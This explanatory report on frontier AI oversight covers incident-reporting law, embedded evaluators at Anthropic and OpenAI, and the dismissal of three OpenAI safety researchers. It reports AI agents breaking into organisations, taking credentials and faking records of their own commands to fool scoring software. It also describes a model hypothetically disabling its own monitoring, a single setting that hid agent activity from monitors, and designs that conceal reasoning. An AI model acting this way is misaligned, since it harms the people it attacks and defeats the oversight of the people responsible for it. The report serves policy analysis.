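METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgments during drafting and redaction. Even an unpaid evaluator could lose future invitations by writing a harsh report. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosures help readers decide how far to trust them.

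The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or the events before 26 June. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Nobody outside the company has therefore published an independent account of who saw the message board in May, or why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed wider access for future investigations, including searches of training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. Standing agreements with evaluators could settle such terms before an incident.

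### Would the law have required a report?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

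1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and harm to people results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

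In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a deadline of 15 days, shortened to five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for the most severe incidents. Fortune (2026) mistakenly attributes the 15-day and two-day deadlines to Article 55.

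New York's RAISE Act will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, which it defines in terms close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these cases.

| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | No. A user did the killing, and eight deaths are below the catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Doubtful. A death can count, but the model would have to have contributed to it |
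| Hugging Face | Arguably, under the fourth category | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers testing |
| Medicare portal | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and nothing published shows the agent deceiving OpenAI | Doubtful, because the harm was minor |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Probably not, for the same reasons | Arguably, because models took credentials and reached real customer systems |

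Hugging Face is the hardest case under California's law. OpenAI lost control of agents that did real damage but injured nobody, so the third category does not apply. However, the agents faked records of their own commands, and the exception for tests probably would not excuse this because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that the faked records were aimed at the scoring software rather than at the company, and that faking a few outputs did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. I expect a cautious company would report anyway, since the state is unlikely to penalise an unnecessary report.

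It is not public whether OpenAI did so. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the absence of a public report is not evidence that none was filed. Fortune's statement that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents is therefore too broad, though no American law requires it to tell the public about most of them. The European Commission is hardly more open. On 7 September it confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on another incident, in which agents took over a German wiki, but it refused to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time.

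The 24-hour rule would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge even if it had existed in June 2025, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a user's threat of violence does not. These incident-reporting duties also do not require a company whose model attacks another organisation to notify that organisation. Australia's government has signalled national AI standards that might go further by obliging companies to report when their systems mistakenly hack someone else.

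All of these deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident or recognises it as one, so a developer that never searches its records faces no deadline. The first person to decide whether an event meets the definition usually works for the developer. SB 53 lets members of the public bypass that person by reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services themselves. An employee could use this route, but section 1107.1 protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities and does not name that office, so she would do better to write to the attorney general too.

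### Incidents nobody disclosed

Of these four victims, only Hugging Face noticed its intruder; Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached did not. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but we can use 25% to see how many cases might be missing. Suppose that AI agents break into 100 organisations, that a quarter of the victims notice, and that the developers independently find 40% of the cases in their own records.

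- The developers find 40 break-ins and can disclose them if they choose.
- Victims alone notice another 15, and may never learn that an AI company was responsible.
- Nobody notices the remaining 45.

The public record would contain 55 incidents at most, and 15 of those might not name an AI company. It would contain fewer if victims or developers did not disclose some, and developers have been reluctant to discuss cases they have not announced. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of the members said OpenAI refused to answer.

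These four incidents cannot show which company has the safest agents. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and published what they found, while a company that has announced nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked. The searches began between July and September, so the cluster of announcements in those months does not show that break-ins became more common. For cases like Tumbler Ridge, successful warnings are mostly missing from the record. When staff persuade a company to call the police and no attack follows, there is usually no news story, so nobody can calculate from press reports how often such warnings succeed.

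Testing by a body outside the companies can fill some of the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation, disclosed that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, some of them directed at real people (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). The institute did not need any developer's approval to look for such behaviour. But because it ran the tests, it was also reporting its own failure.

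## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and the dismissals at OpenAI

In March 2026 one employee of METR, the non-profit that later examined the Hugging Face break-in, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing a single setting was enough to hide an agent's activity from the software. METR also found a bug that had left helper agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

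An embedded evaluator can also give staff a way to report problems without going through a conflicted manager. An engineer who meets a METR employee at the office can talk to someone whom her managers do not pay and who may publish. A manager who wants to withhold a bad test result then has to worry that his staff will mention it to the evaluator. But an evaluator cannot stop a launch and can stay only as long as the company agrees, so much depends on the terms of the evaluator's access.

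Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access". By mid-November the two companies had announced considerably different terms.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes this rule from Anthropic's 15 October announcement. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model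 architecture (the models' internal design).

METR needs no approval to publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. In the Hugging Face investigation that summer, by contrast, OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

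So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is sorting outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. So for the tester whose model explains how to make a poison, the evaluators who know most about her subject might be the ones who need permission to publish. METR could probably still report that a manager had delayed her finding, because that concerns the company's practices.

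METR has already published an assessment that is awkward for its host, Anthropic. Released on 5 November, it examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

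OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, reprints much of what they cover:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about "subversion", or models covertly working against their developer. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
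- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR proposed. The two have not yet agreed the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
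- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed, so they make the best comparison with METR's at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes some of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
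|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access to systems and records | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed models, data and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it cannot technically provide, or whose release would threaten security or intellectual property |
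| Staff they may talk to | Any employee, outside those categories | Employees OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messaging | Internal tools on a par with the risk teams' | No access to Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Publication | No veto; METR may criticise redactions | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

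OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact material just because it is unfavourable. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral source, but it takes several of its examples from the assessors' own announcements.

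### An engineer tries to report a concern

Suppose an engineer notices that her company's newest model has switched off its own monitoring during three internal jobs. Her manager calls it a glitch and leaves the jobs out of the safety records. Two of her colleagues also know.

At Anthropic, she can tell someone on METR's team that afternoon. METR can look for the three jobs in the company's systems, ask the manager why the records omit them, and publish what it finds. If Anthropic insisted on removing details, METR could at least tell readers that it had objected.

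Her identity is less well protected. METR's team uses Anthropic's computers, so she would do better to talk in person than to send a written message, which might leave a trace that the company can read. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written guarantee of privacy would help her more than giving METR another database to search.

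An OpenAI employee first needs to know whether she is on the approved list. If she isn't and approaches Apollo, its staff must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance with her. OpenAI would learn that she wanted to talk before Apollo learned why. If Apollo asked OpenAI to add her to the list, that would also identify her.

If she is on the list, she can speak, and her concern fits Apollo's third claim exactly. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can ask for the records of the three jobs, and OpenAI would break its agreement if it refused only because they looked bad. But if the manager had removed them without telling anyone, the person handling the request might honestly reply that there was nothing to send. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined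 to attest to something, but readers would not know what it was.

The list also makes her easier to identify. If she is the only one of the three on it and Apollo asks about those jobs, the manager can infer that she was the source. At Anthropic, the manager would have three people to suspect.

None of the other assessors is a good substitute. Her three jobs were not part of the training run that METR is studying. Transluce could ask why OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, but could not publish the answer if the model was for internal use only. Goodfire would mostly report to the company. The tester whose model poses a chemical weapons risk would have even fewer options, since none of the four assessments covers chemical weapons. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments either, and a manager who hides a result has probably broken one.

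### Money and invitations

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can afford to meet those conditions. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The computing credits it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about 0.6% of that.

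METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, because each company chooses its own evaluators. This is a milder version of Second Sight's position at the Post Office.

Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The work may be good safety research, but an engineer with a complaint about OpenAI would have reason to take it elsewhere.

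The prospect of a job at the company can also create a conflict of interest for evaluators. *Embedded Assessments* suggests a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, similar to the World Bank's rules for its Inspection Panel. This would be a burden because the pool of experts is small. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had been a founding member of Apollo.

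### The dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that might reason without writing their steps down. Staff currently read models' written steps, known as the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that during the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one by August. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject. Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with its investigation, so Korbak was also in contact with him, through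 OpenAI's Slack and the private messaging app Signal.

On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak, which Greenblatt denies. A week after inspecting the phones, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

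The two sides have since given these accounts, mainly to the Journal and in statements reported by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitoring; Balesni calls the stated reason a pretext |
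| Contact with outside evaluators | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | "talking to METR was my job" (Korbak); Balesni was told he spoke too much to safety organisations |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are basic security practice (Korbak) |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang was told it was the reason; she had asked the company to end her access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |
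| Sharing secrets | They mishandled information outside company procedures | None of them ever gave confidential information to an outsider |
| Explanation | There was a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled |

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, as most employers do, so outsiders cannot test its claim of a further breach. The researchers have been more specific, but they would have little reason to disclose anything that counted against them.

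On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as Altman had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion with outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. They feared that their own cases would become an excuse to limit METR's access.

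OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints in full. They wrote that they do not dismiss people for raising concerns, agreed that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR "strongly" endorsed the letter's recommendations. The public statement did not include the rules on outside contact. When the assessors' terms appeared in November, all three researchers called them a retreat from Altman's promise.

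Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. That could happen even if the dismissals were entirely justified, because people who don't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. An engineer might think there is a 5% chance that talking to METR would break a rule she has never seen. If dismissal would cost her $1 million in pay and shares, the expected cost of the conversation is $50,000, and she may well leave it to somebody else.

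### A rule both sides could read beforehand

The disputed contacts suggest what such a rule would need to specify:

1. **People.** The rule should name individuals and the role in which each is receiving information. Greenblatt was at once Redwood's chief scientist, a METR contractor and the author of a policy proposal. Permission to discuss one of these subjects with Greenblatt might not have covered the others.
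2. **Information.** Staff need a short list of what they may never share, and a named person who decides whether a document is clean enough to send. Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal, but an author's judgment of that may differ from a security officer's.
3. **Tools.** If Signal is forbidden, the rule should say so, and the company should offer a private alternative. Otherwise staff will use what everyone else in the industry uses.
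4. **Approval.** Permission should be in writing and should come within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. Both sides then have the same record of what the company allowed.
5. **Safety concerns.** An employee should not need approval, or a place on a list, to tell an embedded evaluator that somebody is hiding a danger. Without this exception, the first four rules could turn the evaluator into another channel that management controls.
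6. **Breaches.** The company should explain in writing which rule an employee broke and when, distinguish an honest mistake from a leak, and let someone outside the investigation hear an appeal.

Such a rule would have shortened the argument over Signal, because either the company could have cited a ban or Korbak could have cited the lack of one. OpenAI would still have had to investigate who had spoken to The Information. The rule also could only have applied to contacts made after it was published, and according to the letter, policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while Korbak was working on it.

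### Secrets, and what a list costs

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about what staff tell outsiders. A company can't review a remark in advance as it can a document, or take it back afterward. A few sentences about a model's design might save a competitor months of work. Evaluators who visit one company may also visit its rivals next, which is the reason Anthropic gives for withholding architecture from METR. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

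A security officer would want a list of which employees may talk to evaluators, because limiting their number lowers the risk of a leak. Suppose, using invented figures, that each employee on the list has a one in 1,000 chance a year of letting a valuable secret slip. The chance of at least one slip in a year is 63% if 1,000 employees may talk to evaluators, and 3% if only 30 may.

But the list also blocks warnings. If three people know of a danger and the company picks its 30 names at random, the chance that any of the three is on the list is only 9%. In practice a company would choose people who know the systems well, which improves the odds, but those people are also the most likely to work for the manager the warning concerns.

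An evaluator can learn a secret without it reaching a competitor. Anthropic's METR team works under binding agreements and apart from METR's other staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on something else. *Embedded Assessments* suggests further controls, such as company-managed devices and limits on copying material off site. If these kept 95% of slips from going any further, the chance of a real leak would be about 5% a year without the list and 0.15% with it. On these figures, the company would lose about nine in ten warnings to reduce the yearly risk of a leak by roughly five percentage points. I think that is a bad trade-off for safety concerns, though it may be a sensible one for ordinary technical conversation.

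Architecture is harder because the three researchers' warnings were about it. An Anthropic engineer who believed that a new design would hide a model's reasoning could not freely describe that design to METR. According to Clubic, Anthropic tries to share such information after internal approval when the stakes justify it, which leaves the decision with the company. A simpler, partial solution is for the engineer to suggest, without explaining why, that METR measure how much of its reasoning the model still writes down. METR can run that test without knowing how the design works.

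### Where an evaluator takes a serious finding

An evaluator who confirms the engineer's story still needs somebody to act on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving a senior safety executive the first chance to act, then the board, and finally government. A government agency would receive a report written for it, with few redactions. The agreement would define beforehand what justifies going to government, such as a likely breach of law or an imminent danger.

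For now, the paper recommends that companies adopt only the first two steps, because they host evaluators voluntarily and might refuse if the agreement included government. This concession is realistic, but it leaves the final decision with the company when the board also wants to launch. The paper does not settle what should trigger each step. It notes that an evaluator who has left may not discover until the next review that the company ignored a finding, and Apollo will leave OpenAI after four months.

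Reporting first to the safety executive and then to the board can also take too long. If each had a week to respond, the tester's model would have been on sale for five days before the board had to answer. When a finding concerns a launch, an evaluator should be able to write to both at once.

Evaluators also need protection. The paper recommends that companies promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Agreements should make exceptions to confidentiality for reports to the authorities, and should forbid retaliation by the developer or by the evaluator's own employer. The employer has a conflict of interest too, because it could lose its access if one of its staff calls a regulator. The paper acknowledges that these protections would expose companies to more liability and that their limits are hard to define.

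They would not cover the engineer who spoke to the evaluator. Neither California's section 1107.1 nor OpenAI's policy includes METR among those who can receive reports. A company could cover that engineer by stating in its policy that it will treat a safety concern raised with an embedded evaluator as an internal report, with the same promise against retaliation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went public instead, resigning days after METR published its report on OpenAI's agents and warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely online and, KJZZ reports, caught lawmakers' attention. Amodei and Altman then endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can keep up.

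It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter on pacing in July, and METR's findings were already alarming people, including Coxon. But a resignation is easier to follow than a technical report, and a researcher who gives up a job at a leading company is plainly not speaking to please an employer.

A general warning is enough for a lawmaker to call for a hearing or draft a bill, but a regulator can do much less with one. It does not identify a model, a test or a date, so officials have no particular document to demand. By contrast, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, the state cited 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

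People who go public have a legal reason to keep their statements general. Someone who published internal test results could be sued over trade secrets, without the federal immunity that covers a confidential report to an official. A researcher in Coxon's position who did have evidence of a specific danger could send it to the attorney general in confidence and then resign publicly. The order matters because, after leaving, the researcher could no longer consult company records to answer an investigator's follow-up questions.
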